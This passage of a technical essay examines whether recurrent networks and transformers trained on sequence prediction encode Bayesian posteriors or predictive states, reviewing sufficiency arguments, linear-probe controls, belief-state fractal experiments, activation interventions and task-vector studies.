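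This literature uses the term "belief state" in two ways, which is confusing. Shai and colleagues use it for the distribution over hidden states (the second column of the table). Papers on training transformers often use it for any summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future, whether or not that summary contains a distribution over hidden variables.

### Why a recurrent network needs the equivalent of a posterior

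A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward only a list of numbers, its *state*. An argument that this state must determine the posterior has three premises:

1. The new state depends only on the old state and the new observation.
2. At every later step, whatever observations arrive, the network computes the exact posterior predictive distribution for the next one from its state.
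3. Different posteriors over the latent task parameter give different probabilities to at least one future sequence.

Suppose two contexts leave the network in the same state. It then outputs the same prediction after both, and by premise 2 this prediction is correct for both. If the same observation follows each context, the network is again in the same state by premise 1, so the next correct predictions are also the same. Repeating this step shows that the two contexts have the same correct one-step predictions along every continuation. Multiplying these predictions gives the same probability for every future sequence, so by premise 3 the two contexts have the same posterior. The state therefore determines the posterior.

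Shalizi and Shalizi state the core of this in general form. If a summary is sufficient for predicting the next step, and can be updated using only its previous value and the new observation, then it is sufficient for predicting the whole future. They take the result from an earlier paper by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, *Computational Mechanics*.

In the repeating process, a recurrent network can make errors later if it merges two pasts that lead to the same next-symbol prediction. After both "10" and "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the symbol after that must be 1 in the first case ("100") and 0 in the second ("010"). A network in the same state after "10" and "01" would give the same prediction after the extra 0, so it would be wrong in at least one case.

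For coins, premise 3 follows from de Finetti's theorem, so an exact recurrent predictor must be in different states after 1 head in 2 tosses and after 5 in 10. But the premise can fail for other details of a task. If two mints make coins with the same distribution of biases, the tosses give no evidence about which mint made the coin, and an optimal predictor doesn't need to store any information about the mint. The conclusion therefore covers only tasks that can be distinguished using the observations.

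The conclusion is also only that a function from states to posteriors exists, so the state can hold the information in any format. The three-line program that counts heads and tosses meets the first two premises, and its state is two counts. The argument would apply equally to a network that scrambled those counts with any reversible code. Whether a simple probe can read the posterior from a trained network's state is a separate, empirical question.

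### Where the argument fails

Premise 2 requires correct predictions at every later step, but episodes are finite. Suppose a signal indicates that only one toss remains. The correct prediction for that toss is 1/2 after either 1 head in 2 tosses or 5 heads in 10, so the network needs to keep only that number, whichever history it saw. If k tosses remain, it needs the first k moments of the posterior.

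A network that answers one query and stops, as prior-fitted networks do, is always in this position. The information it has to store depends on when it sees the query. If a recurrent network reads the data before the query, it must store enough to answer any query it might receive. In the regression example, that means storing as much information as the posterior contains, because the predictions for all inputs together determine the mean and variance of $w$. With a coin, the only possible query is the next toss, so the posterior mean is enough.

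A network can also predict almost optimally while its state gives a badly wrong spread for the posterior. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.0158, and after 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses, it has one of 0.0112. A network that treated the shorter record as the longer one would still give the next toss the correct probability of heads, 0.5. If that toss were a head, the network would then predict 0.50025 instead of 0.50050, which adds about one ten-millionth to its loss. Even over an endless run of tosses, the extra loss would total only about 0.15. Training therefore puts hardly any pressure on a network to distinguish the two records. Shai and colleagues list the effect of near-optimal prediction on stored beliefs as an open question.

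The argument's most important failure is for transformers, which do not satisfy premise 1. When a transformer predicts toss 34, it can attend to all of tosses 1 to 33, so its information about earlier tosses does not have to come from the activations at toss 33. In the repeating process, a transformer could output 1/2 after "10" and store nothing else at that position. If another 0 arrived, it could reread "100" and work out that a 1 must follow. The whole context still determines the posterior, as any complete record of the data does, but the activations at one position need not.

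*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that a network can predict the next item perfectly even if the activations that feed its output don't contain enough information to predict the rest of the sequence. It also proves that training a network to predict each of the next several items separately doesn't guarantee that the activations contain this information. For example, if a coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, each future toss has the same probability of heads as a fair coin's, so predicting the tosses separately doesn't capture the fact that they will all match.

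Shai and colleagues acknowledge that it is "much less obvious" what the recurrent result implies for transformers. They hypothesize that an optimal transformer also holds everything relevant to the future at each position, spread across its layers, and they test this with probes. They argue intuitively that a network that discards a distinction now will lack it when a later prediction depends on it. This is right for a recurrent network, but a transformer can recover the distinction from the earlier items. If trained transformers do hold such information at each position, the reason must be how training works or what is easiest for the architecture to compute, since optimal prediction alone doesn't require it.

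An additional training loss can supply the missing premise. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues train a small extra network to predict the transformer's next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next item. They prove that if these predictions and the transformer's next-item predictions are both perfect, the activations at each position determine the distribution over all future items. The proof resembles the argument for recurrent networks, except that the update rule is learned rather than built in. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) applies the same loss to a language model, also to make up for the lack of pressure on transformers to compress their history.

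*The Belief State Transformer* trains a network on the beginning of a sequence and a later part of it. The network learns to predict both the item that follows the beginning and the item just before the later part. In one test, it had to write out the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. It solved all three types of graph, while an ordinary transformer did no better than choosing an arm at random. This is good evidence that the extra training helps, but it doesn't show that optimal prediction requires a predictive state at each position, because the ordinary transformer's predictions were far from optimal.

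### Storing predictions in place of a posterior

Even a summary sufficient for predicting the whole future need not be a distribution over hidden variables. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed keeping a list of predictions instead. They define a *test* as a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction as the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, from which one can compute the prediction for every other test.

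Updating the list requires no hidden state. After a new observation $x$, the prediction for a test $t$ is the old prediction for "$x$, then $t$" divided by the old prediction for $x$. Both old predictions can be computed from the list, because the list determines the prediction for every test.

Littman and colleagues prove that if a process has a model with a finite number of hidden states, a list with no more tests than hidden states is enough, even if all other predictions must be weighted sums of the listed ones. Sometimes far fewer tests are enough. In their example, a system has five states in a row. A "float" action moves it one place left or right at random, and a "reset" action returns it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 only if a reset occurs when the system is already there. Two predictions are enough: the probability of a 1 after an immediate reset, and the probability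 of a 1 after one float and a reset. They start at 1 and 0.5 and fall as the floats add up, so together they determine how many floats have occurred since the last reset. Using only two tests requires a more complicated update, because a list that uses only weighted sums needs five.

A distribution over hidden states always yields the predictions. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) gives the rule as a matrix product,

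$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{b}\,U,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ lists the probabilities of the hidden states, and each row of $U$ lists the probabilities of the tests starting from one hidden state.

Going back from predictions to the distribution is possible if no row of $U$ is a weighted combination of the others. The repeating process meets this condition. Let $a$ be the probability that the next symbol is 0, and $c$ the probability that the one after is 0. (Strictly, $c$ is the sum of two tests, "00" and "10".) Then the probability that the random bit comes next is

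$$\tfrac{2}{3}(a + 2c - 1),$$

which gives 1/3, 0 and 1 for the three rows of the table. The probabilities of the other two positions follow in the same way, so a network that stored $a$ and $c$ would hold exactly as much information as one that stored the distribution over positions.

Predictions can also determine the posterior in the coin example. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the predicted probability that the next toss is heads is 0.176, and the probability that the next two are both heads is 0.0353. Someone who knows that the posterior is a Beta distribution can recover its parameters, 6 and 28, from these two numbers. If the coin could have only $K$ known biases, the predictions for runs of up to $K - 1$ heads would determine the posterior over them.

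The conversion fails if a model contains redundant hidden states. If one hidden state is split into two copies that behave identically, many distributions over the copies yield the same predictions for every test, so the predictions alone cannot determine which distribution is right. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden-state models can generate the same process. These models all give the same predictions for tests, but the posterior over hidden states depends on which model one picks.

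Some processes have no finite hidden-state model to convert to. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) cites one discovered by Herbert Jaeger. Predictions for three tests are enough to track it, but no model with a finite number of hidden states reproduces it exactly. The difference arises because the update rule for a list of predictions can use negative numbers, while a hidden-state model's update rule uses probabilities, which cannot be negative.

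## What probes find inside trained predictors

An optimal transformer could discard its predictive state at each position and recompute what it needs later, so only experiments can show whether trained networks keep that state. Most of these experiments use linear probes.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose the coin network has 64 activations at toss 32. A researcher runs it on many sequences and records, for each one, the list of activations $\mathbf{a}$ and the correct value $b$ of some quantity, such as the posterior mean. Linear regression then finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $c$ for which the estimate

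$$\hat b = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + c$$

has the smallest average squared error. The network itself doesn't change. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in $b$ that the probe accounts for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

A linear probe can only weight its inputs and add them up, so it tests the format of the information as well as its presence. Suppose one activation at toss 32 is the number of heads, $h$, and the others are noise. The posterior mean is $(h+1)/34$, which a linear probe recovers perfectly. The posterior variance is

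$$\frac{(h+1)(33-h)}{34^2 \times 35},$$

a symmetrical hump that peaks at 16 heads. Under a uniform prior every number of heads is equally probable, so the best straight line through the hump is flat and the probe scores 0. A probe with a hidden layer could score nearly 1, but only by working out the variance itself. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at that point, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

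### Controls

With 64 weights and a constant, a probe can fit almost any values for 65 contexts, so researchers score it on contexts left out of the fit. They can also shuffle the targets, giving each context another context's correct answer, and if the probe still does well, it is fitting noise.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a version of this control for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. In one comparison, probes on a language model's layer and on a random representation predicted parts of speech with similar accuracy, but the probe on the trained layer had much higher selectivity.

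*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity, meaning much higher probe accuracy on the real labels than on random ones, as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained network instead of a trained one. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, because some representations make the labels easier to memorize.

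An untrained network is a useful baseline because it mixes its inputs at random, and a probe can often recover a good deal from the mixture. The evidence about training is how much better the probe does on the trained network. Researchers can also probe for rival quantities that the theory doesn't predict the network will hold. For a predictor network, the most important rival is the one-step prediction. For example, the posterior mean of a coin's bias is the same as the one-step prediction, so a probe that recovers it has found only what the network already outputs.

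### Means, hidden states and rectangles

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) trained three-layer transformers on three kinds of sequence and probed the embedding, their term for the 128 activations at the last item.

The first kind was exchangeable data: coin tosses, draws from an exponential distribution, and draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and precision. On 1,000 test sequences, linear probes recovered the mean in all three cases. The mean was the only statistic probed for the coin and the exponential distribution, but for the normal distribution the probes also recovered the precision. Zhang and colleagues regard this as better evidence that the network infers the whole distribution, because the best strategy under its loss is to predict the mean of the numbers so far.

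If the network only has to predict the mean, though, it never needs the variance, at this step or any later one, so the sufficiency argument can't explain why the variance is there. The variance may be a by-product of how the network computes other things. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes evidence that a probe can recover properties irrelevant to a network's task.

Zhang and colleagues also probed for the moments of the posterior. Linear probes were less accurate on the higher moments, and adding a hidden layer to the probe improved the results. As with the number of heads, the hidden layer may have done part of the calculation itself.

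Zhang and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on how the network gets these statistics. In the first, they drew the data from a different prior, which moved the centre of the normal means from 1 to 5 and increased their spread. They report that the probes still worked well. But the average and variance of a sample don't depend on the prior, so a network that only tracked those statistics would pass this test without representing a posterior. In the second, they tried to recover the first ten numbers from the activations at the tenth. The probe recovered the tenth perfectly and the other nine only roughly. This matters because a linear probe could have computed the average, which is a weighted sum, from a stored record of the numbers.

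The second kind of data came from a process with four hidden states and 64 symbols. A probe on the activations after the latest symbol recovered the distribution over the next hidden state with 91 percent accuracy. Accuracy was much lower for several rival targets, but some of them depended on a symbol the network had not yet seen, so no representation could have supplied them. In a fairer comparison, using activations that include that symbol, accuracy was 87 percent for the posterior over the current state and 81 percent for the state at the end of the single most probable path. The difference is in the expected direction but not large.

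In the third setting, each sequence consisted of points scattered evenly over one of 784 rectangles on a grid. The rectangle stayed fixed within a sequence, so it was a latent task parameter. Accuracy was 87 percent after 20 points and 99.5 percent after 50 when the grid lines were equally spaced, and 66 and 88.5 percent when they were not.

These scores are weak evidence about whether the network encodes a graded posterior, because the correct posterior usually puts nearly all its probability on the smallest rectangle that contains the points. If the points fit inside a rectangle six units wide, widening it to seven makes 20 points about 22 times less probable and 50 points over 2,000 times less probable. A network can find the smallest rectangle from four numbers, the points' extremes in each direction.

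### When a correct prediction comes from an insufficient summary

Zhang and colleagues support these experiments with a proposition about exchangeable sequences. Under this proposition, a network's embedding is a sufficient statistic if the network computes the correct next-step prediction from it at every context length. The embedding would then determine the posterior.

The coin is a counterexample. If the embedding is just the prediction, $(h+1)/(n+2)$, the network predicts as well as possible but has the same embedding after 1 head in 2 tosses as after 5 in 10.

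For coins, adding the length of the context to the embedding fixes this, since a prediction of 1/2 after 2 tosses implies exactly 1 head. But the fix doesn't work for all data. In one counterexample, a third of the balls in an urn are white, and the rest are equally likely to be all red, all blue, or half of each. Someone draws two balls with replacement. If both are white, the three possibilities remain equally likely, so the prediction for the next draw is 1/3 for each colour. If one is red and the other blue, the urn must contain both colours, and the prediction is again 1/3 for each. The two contexts have the same length and the same prediction but different posteriors. If the next ball is red, the probability of another red rises to 5/9 after the two whites but stays at 1/3 after the red and blue.

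The proof relies on predictive sufficiency being equivalent to ordinary sufficiency. The two are equivalent only if the summary is enough to predict all future observations jointly, but Zhang and colleagues define predictive sufficiency by the next observation alone. The proposition is correct under the stronger definition, but a transformer's embedding is not guaranteed to meet that definition.

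### Belief states in small transformers

Shai and colleagues tested the same idea on processes whose hidden state keeps changing. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. In the settings Riechers and co-workers later used, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each other state with probability 0.05. The process then emits the symbol matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each other symbol with probability 0.075.

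An observer who starts with no information and sees an A assigns the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B follows, the probabilities become 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the transformer's final layer to these points, and the map's outputs reproduced the fractal.

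Several controls support the result. The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted on 20 percent of the data also reproduced it on the rest. A map fitted after shuffling the belief states among the contexts sent every activation to the middle of the triangle, so the regression doesn't produce a fractal from arbitrary data.

None of these controls tests the one-step prediction as a rival. In Mess3, with the same settings, the probability of the next symbol is

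$$P(\text{next symbol matches state } k) = 0.114 + 0.659\, b_k,$$

where $b_k$ is the current probability of state $k$. The belief state is therefore a rescaled version of the next-symbol prediction. A network that predicts Mess3 well must contain this information by the time it produces its output, and the fractal is also the pattern of its predictions.

The random-random-XOR process is a better test. It repeatedly emits groups of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows where each group starts gives the second bit a 1/2 probability of being 1, whether the first bit was 0 or 1. But the observer still needs to remember the first bit to predict the third. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which share a next-symbol prediction.

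A linear map again recovered the belief states. Shai and colleagues then measured the distances between pairs of recovered points. Distances between the correct belief states explained 95 percent of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31 percent. The comparison is less independent than it seems, because the regression had already been fitted to match the points to the belief states. The successful fit is still informative, because if the activations had contained only the next-symbol prediction, all belief states with the same prediction would have been mapped to the same point.

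This worked only when the probe read all the layers together. No single layer, including the last, represented the belief states well. Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer only needs to predict the next symbol, so the network can drop other distinctions before then. The result doesn't show that the network assembles the whole belief state in any one place, because a probe that reads every layer can combine partial results that the network itself may never combine.

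The task doesn't require the linear format either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand in 2024. It solves the random-random-XOR process perfectly, but its activations don't represent the belief states linearly. Training seems to favour a linear format, at least in these small systems, which had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols.

### Predictive states that are not distributions

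The hidden-state models in these experiments are the smallest that generate the data. For such a model, the posterior over hidden states and the predictive state carry the same information, so probing for one also finds the other. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), Riechers, Elliott and Shai used processes that no finite hidden-state model can generate.

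The Bloch Walk is a process with four symbols. A single quantum bit could generate it, but no model with finitely many hidden states can. Its predictive state is a point in a disc, given by two coordinates that are not probabilities of hidden states. The networks and their training were ordinary, and "quantum" describes only the mathematics of the most compact model of the data.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network on eight-symbol contexts from this process and three others. Linear maps recovered the predictive states from all the trained networks but fit untrained networks poorly. For the Bloch Walk and a process called Moon, which has neither a finite classical nor a finite quantum model, they also compared the angles between pairs of recovered states with the correct angles. The $R^2$ was at least 0.99, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for a rival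 set of belief states.

The alternative tested was an approximation that uses only the last three symbols, which is easy to beat. A harder test would use a finite generator with redundant hidden states, whose posterior distinguishes between states that make no difference to the data. Riechers and colleagues did not make that comparison, but they give a good theoretical reason to expect the smaller predictive state to match the network's activations better. The network is trained only on the data, so nothing in training favours the hidden states of one generator over those of another that produces the same process.

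The formulas for these processes show which results go beyond one-step prediction. In the Bloch Walk, for instance, each next-symbol probability is 0.25 plus or minus 0.069 times one of the two coordinates, so these probabilities alone determine the point in the disc.

| Process | Numbers that specify the predictive state | Free numbers in the next-symbol prediction | Does the prediction determine the state? |
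|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Bloch Walk | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Moon | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| FRDN | 3 | 1 | No |
| Random-random-XOR | 4 | 1 | No |

The best evidence in the 2025 paper comes from its least prominent example, FRDN. FRDN has only two symbols, so its next-symbol distribution is a single probability, which can't specify the three numbers in its predictive state. Probes still recovered that state from all four kinds of network.

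### Recurrent networks and the order of tosses

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal states of recurrent networks with those of Bayes-optimal agents. They used ten prediction tasks, including coin tosses, and four tasks with two slot machines. In each task, the latent variable stayed fixed throughout a 20-step episode. A Bayes-optimal predictor of the coin tosses needs to keep only the numbers of heads and tails.

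They tested whether each system could *simulate* the other. A small network learned to translate one system's states into the other's. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and checked whether the second system, starting from a translated state, gave the same output as the first.

Translating from the trained network to the Bayes-optimal agent worked almost perfectly. In the reverse direction, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably, probably because the network's state contains more than it needs. The Bayes-optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different states, and no translation can turn one state into two. This is compatible with the argument that an exact recurrent predictor must have different states for different posteriors, because it can still have several states for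 the same posterior.

The states of untrained networks could often be translated into Bayesian states about as easily as those of trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network maps almost every history to a different state and so preserves the history. When untrained states can be translated this well, translating a trained network's states adds little evidence beyond any match between its outputs and the Bayesian ones. Successfully translating Bayesian states into network states would have shown that training made the network discard the order of the tosses, but the result was mixed.

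### One generator for the whole sequence

A more recent experiment combines a latent task with a changing hidden state. In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, a blog post with initial results, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) drew each training sequence from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. They chose the process at random, with equal probabilities, and kept it fixed for all 127 symbols. Both processes use the same three symbols, so no single symbol reveals which one is active. Such a mixture is *nonergodic*, meaning that even an endless sequence shows the statistics of only one of the two processes.

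In the simplest case, the tosses come from one of two equally probable coins, the first landing heads 30 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. Each head multiplies the odds on the second coin by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so after two heads and a tail the second coin has probability 0.7. The chance of heads on the next toss is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Here the prediction determines the posterior, so finding the posterior in the activations would again show only that the network predicts well.

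With two Mess3 processes, an observer has to infer both which process is active and which state it is in. The correct belief is a distribution over six states, three for each process:

$$\mathbf{b} = (w_1\mathbf{b}_1,\; w_2\mathbf{b}_2),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the posterior probabilities of the two processes, and $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ are the distributions over states if that process is the active one. Suppose the first process has probability 0.9, with state probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second has state probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The six numbers are then 0.72, 0.09, 0.09, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02.

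Ray and colleagues derived from this that the activations should contain a separate triangular fractal for each process, with its size proportional to the posterior probability of that process. As evidence for one process accumulates, its triangle should grow and the other should shrink to a point. Plotted over many contexts, each triangle should trace out a cone.

They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol and fitted a linear map from its activations to the six numbers. On held-out contexts, the map reached an $R^2$ of about 0.985 after the third layer, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network, and the two cones were visible. The activations varied in fewer dimensions when the context clearly favoured one process, as expected from the shrinking triangle.

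The next-symbol prediction cannot account for this result, since it has only two free numbers and the belief has five. The first three of the six recovered numbers add up to the posterior probability of the first process, so the linear map also gives a posterior over a latent that stays fixed for the whole sequence. Of the results described here, this is the best evidence for an *encoded posterior* over a latent task. The untrained network's 0.45 shows that a linear map can recover a fair amount of the belief from a random mixture of the symbols, so training added only the improvement over that figure.

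Ray and colleagues point out that a network could store the same information in the same number of dimensions without forming cones. It would keep the posterior over processes separate from the two distributions over states, and the triangles would stay the same size. They predicted cones by assuming that the network updates its belief linearly, apart from rescaling, and computes its predictions linearly from that belief. The predicted shapes appeared most clearly when the network's initial weights were small, so they may depend on details of training as well as on the data.

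The mixture had only two possible tasks. For a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1, the posterior is a curve determined by the numbers of heads and tails. Ray and colleagues leave open whether a network stores such a belief or computes what it needs from running tallies. A linear probe for the posterior variance at toss 32 could help distinguish the two possibilities. It would fail if the activations held only the number of heads, and succeed if the network had already computed the variance.

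## Whether encoded task information is used

Even if a linear probe recovers the posterior variance from the coin network's activations at toss 32, the network's predictions may not depend on it. If every later step gave the variance zero weight, the network would return the same probabilities whatever the variance was, and the probe would score just as well.

An *intervention* tests whether a network uses an encoded quantity. Researchers change that quantity in the activations while the network runs, then compare the output with the correct prediction for the new value. In Mess3, the process with three hidden states and three symbols, the correct probability that the next symbol is B is 0.163 after the sequence A and 0.504 after AB. If a researcher runs the network on A but swaps in the belief for AB, the network's probability of B should rise from 0.163 to 0.504. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*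 (2026) applies a similar test to discrete states inferred from a transformer's activations, using processes that the experimenters specified, so they know the correct effect in advance.

### An accurate probe with no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test on the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. They compared three ways of finding the directions in activation space that encode the belief: ordinary linear regression, *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on large weights, and *Distributed Alignment Search*. The last searches for directions whose replacement changes the output correctly, without any decoding.

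| Method | Squared error in decoding the belief | Squared error of predictions after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate probe was useless for steering the network. The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction $v$ of the activations, the weight is

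$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v, f)}{\mathrm{var}(v) + \lambda/n},$$

where $f$ is the target, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the size of the ridge penalty, which is zero for ordinary regression. Suppose the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. A second direction, which the network ignores, has a standard deviation of only 0.001 and a covariance of 0.00001. It accounts for a hundredth of a percent of the variation in a target with variance 1, yet its weight is 10. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 then moves the ignored direction by 0.1 and the useful one by 0.005, so the output hardly changes. With $\lambda/n$ at 0.001, the weight on the ignored direction drops to 0.01, and the same edit moves the useful direction by 2.

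In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance held over 90 percent of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Testing on new sequences did not reveal this, because the ordinary probe still decoded them about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern when they probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, but there the ordinary probe did much worse on new names. They recommend choosing the ridge penalty by how well interventions work.

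Shai and colleagues had also used ordinary regression, so their near-perfect fractal may have come partly from directions that don't affect the network's predictions. The ridge probe's fractal is visibly distorted, but it comes from directions that do affect them. This gives only limited support for belief states, because the belief in Mess3 is just a rescaled next-symbol prediction, and the interventions were made just before the output, where the network must hold that prediction anyway.

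### Replacing one belief and leaving another

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on two processes, where the output of each selects the settings of the other. An exact predictor can track a separate belief about each process. The researchers replaced a transformer's encoded belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence and left its belief about the other unchanged. They then compared the transformer's prediction with the exact Bayesian prediction for that combination of beliefs.

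The edits closed about 98 percent of the gap between having no effect and matching the Bayesian prediction. Partly replacing a belief gave intermediate predictions, which suggests the network responds to graded beliefs and not only to the most probable state. But the method did not work on every process they tried. Like Emneby and colleagues, and for much the same reason, they found that editing activations along the probe's own directions was unreliable, so they fitted a second regression that predicts the activations from the beliefs.

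Ehrlich and colleagues edited the last layer's activations at the last position in the sequence. The network uses those activations only to produce the next prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the encoded beliefs affect that prediction, but it cannot show that the network carries a belief forward and updates it.

Results for pretrained language models are mixed. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that replacing the encoded belief about a hidden state steered a model's predictions as intended. But in OLMo-2-1B, interventions failed entirely, even when they replaced the full activation vector, although a probe decoded the correct belief well. The model may compute its prediction from other positions or layers that the interventions don't reach.

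### Forcing the task through a bottleneck

In these experiments the hidden state changes as the sequence unfolds. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) studied latents that stay fixed within a context, and they changed the architecture as well as the activations. They suspected that transformers generalize poorly because the models compare the query directly with the examples, as in the kernel calculation, and never infer the task.

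The standard model was an eight-layer transformer in which the query could attend to every example. In the alternative model, a four-layer transformer condensed the examples into one short vector. A second network, either another four-layer transformer or a simple feedforward network, received only that vector and the query. The models had similar numbers of parameters, and each context contained between 16 and 128 examples.

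The tasks fell into three groups:

- Regression, with labels from a line, a sum of sine waves or a small random neural network, among others.
- Classification, with a linear or nonlinear boundary.
- Reasoning and biology. One task used the pattern puzzles known as Raven's Progressive Matrices. Another, Alchemy, asks how potions transform stones under hidden rules. A third asks for the activity of genes in a cell after researchers have switched off one or two others.

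For regression and classification, Mittal and colleagues tested generalization by drawing queries with three times the standard deviation used in training. With a one-dimensional input, about a third of these queries lie more than three training standard deviations from the centre, compared with 0.3 percent in training. For the third group, they tested new combinations of latent components that had each occurred in training.

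The bottleneck gave no general advantage. On familiar data, all the models did well, and the standard transformer was usually slightly better. On the wider regression queries, all of them failed, though the standard transformer lost slightly less accuracy. On classification and the unseen combinations, all of them generalized fairly well, with little difference between them.

A linear probe decoded the right latents from the bottleneck accurately on most tasks, and much better than a linear probe on the raw examples. The exceptions were nonlinear regression and the classification tasks, where the examples may not determine the latents. Training the bottleneck explicitly to reveal the true latents hardly helped, so missing latents probably don't explain the earlier result.

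Supplying the true prediction function helped a great deal. For linear regression, this meant converting the bottleneck vector into a slope and multiplying the query by it. If the bottleneck correctly encodes a slope of 2, a learned second network might correctly return 4 for a query of 2 but return 8 instead of 12 for a query of 6, because it learned to multiply only over the range it saw in training. With the true function built in, the models effectively solved most of the tasks where that function was known, even outside the training range. Nonlinear regression was again the exception, perhaps because its latents, the weights of a neural network, are too hard to infer from examples.

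Both models used information from the examples, since neither could predict without it. It is harder to tell whether a particular latent is encoded in a specific place in the network, where changing it would change the prediction correctly. Mittal and colleagues tested this on Alchemy, whose rules have three components. They took two contexts that differed in one component and copied the activations in a ten-dimensional subspace from one run into the other. They then checked whether the model predicted the stone that the altered rules would produce. Using Distributed Alignment Search, they found such a subspace in the bottleneck but not in the standard transformer. The standard transformer may still use the rules, with the information spread over many layers and positions.

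The bottleneck's single vector could hold both a mean and a spread for the latent, but Mittal and colleagues decoded and changed only the latent's value, not any uncertainty about it. In linear regression there was also almost no uncertainty to represent, because the labels had no noise and every context had at least 16 examples, when one or two would determine the line. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an accurate posterior would have helped when the examples left the task uncertain.

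### Transplanting a task

Researchers have found something like this bottleneck in language models that weren't designed to have one. Roee Hendel and co-workers (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) gave a model several examples of a task, such as words with their translations, and copied its activations at one position in a middle layer. When they inserted these activations into a run with a new word and no examples, the model often performed the task on that word. Eric Todd and co-workers (2024) built *function vectors* by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for one task. Adding a function vector to the activations in an unrelated context could make the model perform the task there.

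Transplanting the vector changes which function the model applies, while the function's input comes from the new context. This is good evidence that the vector carries usable task information. Mittal and colleagues cite both papers as cases in which transformers infer a task and then apply it, but they also note other evidence that transformers usually compare the query with the examples.

A transplanted vector can carry the identity of a task without encoding a posterior over tasks. With the earlier pair of coins, which land heads 30 and 70 percent of the time, the correct probability of heads after two heads and a tail is 0.58. A vector that meant "second coin" would produce 0.7 instead. Even a vector that produced 0.58 might stand for a single coin with that bias. One more head would distinguish the two, because the prediction should rise to 0.638 if the vector encodes uncertainty between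 the coins and stay at 0.58 if it encodes one known bias. Task-vector experiments usually rely on examples that make the task clear, so they don't test whether the vector encodes uncertainty.

Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, trained transformers on sequences from about 12,000 related hidden-state processes, for which they could compute the exact Bayesian prediction. The transformers matched this prediction at the very start of a sequence, did worst over the next symbols, while many processes were still plausible, and improved as the evidence narrowed the possibilities. Larger models also did worst while the process was ambiguous.

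Gagnon and colleagues then built a predictor that uses a distribution over task vectors. They summarized a 100-symbol sequence, long enough to identify its process, by averaging a transformer's activations. They trained one network to generate plausible summaries from a short context and another to predict the next symbol given a summary. Averaging the predictions over several sampled summaries approximates the integral over tasks in the posterior predictive distribution. For the smallest transformer, with 1.1 million parameters, the predictions came closer to the Bayesian ones as the number of samples grew. For the largest, the method did worse than the original network however many samples they used. They didn't count the parameters of the network that generates the summaries, so the comparison favours their method. The experiment shows that a distribution over task vectors can support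 prediction, but it doesn't show that an ordinary transformer holds one.

### Steering as a change of prior

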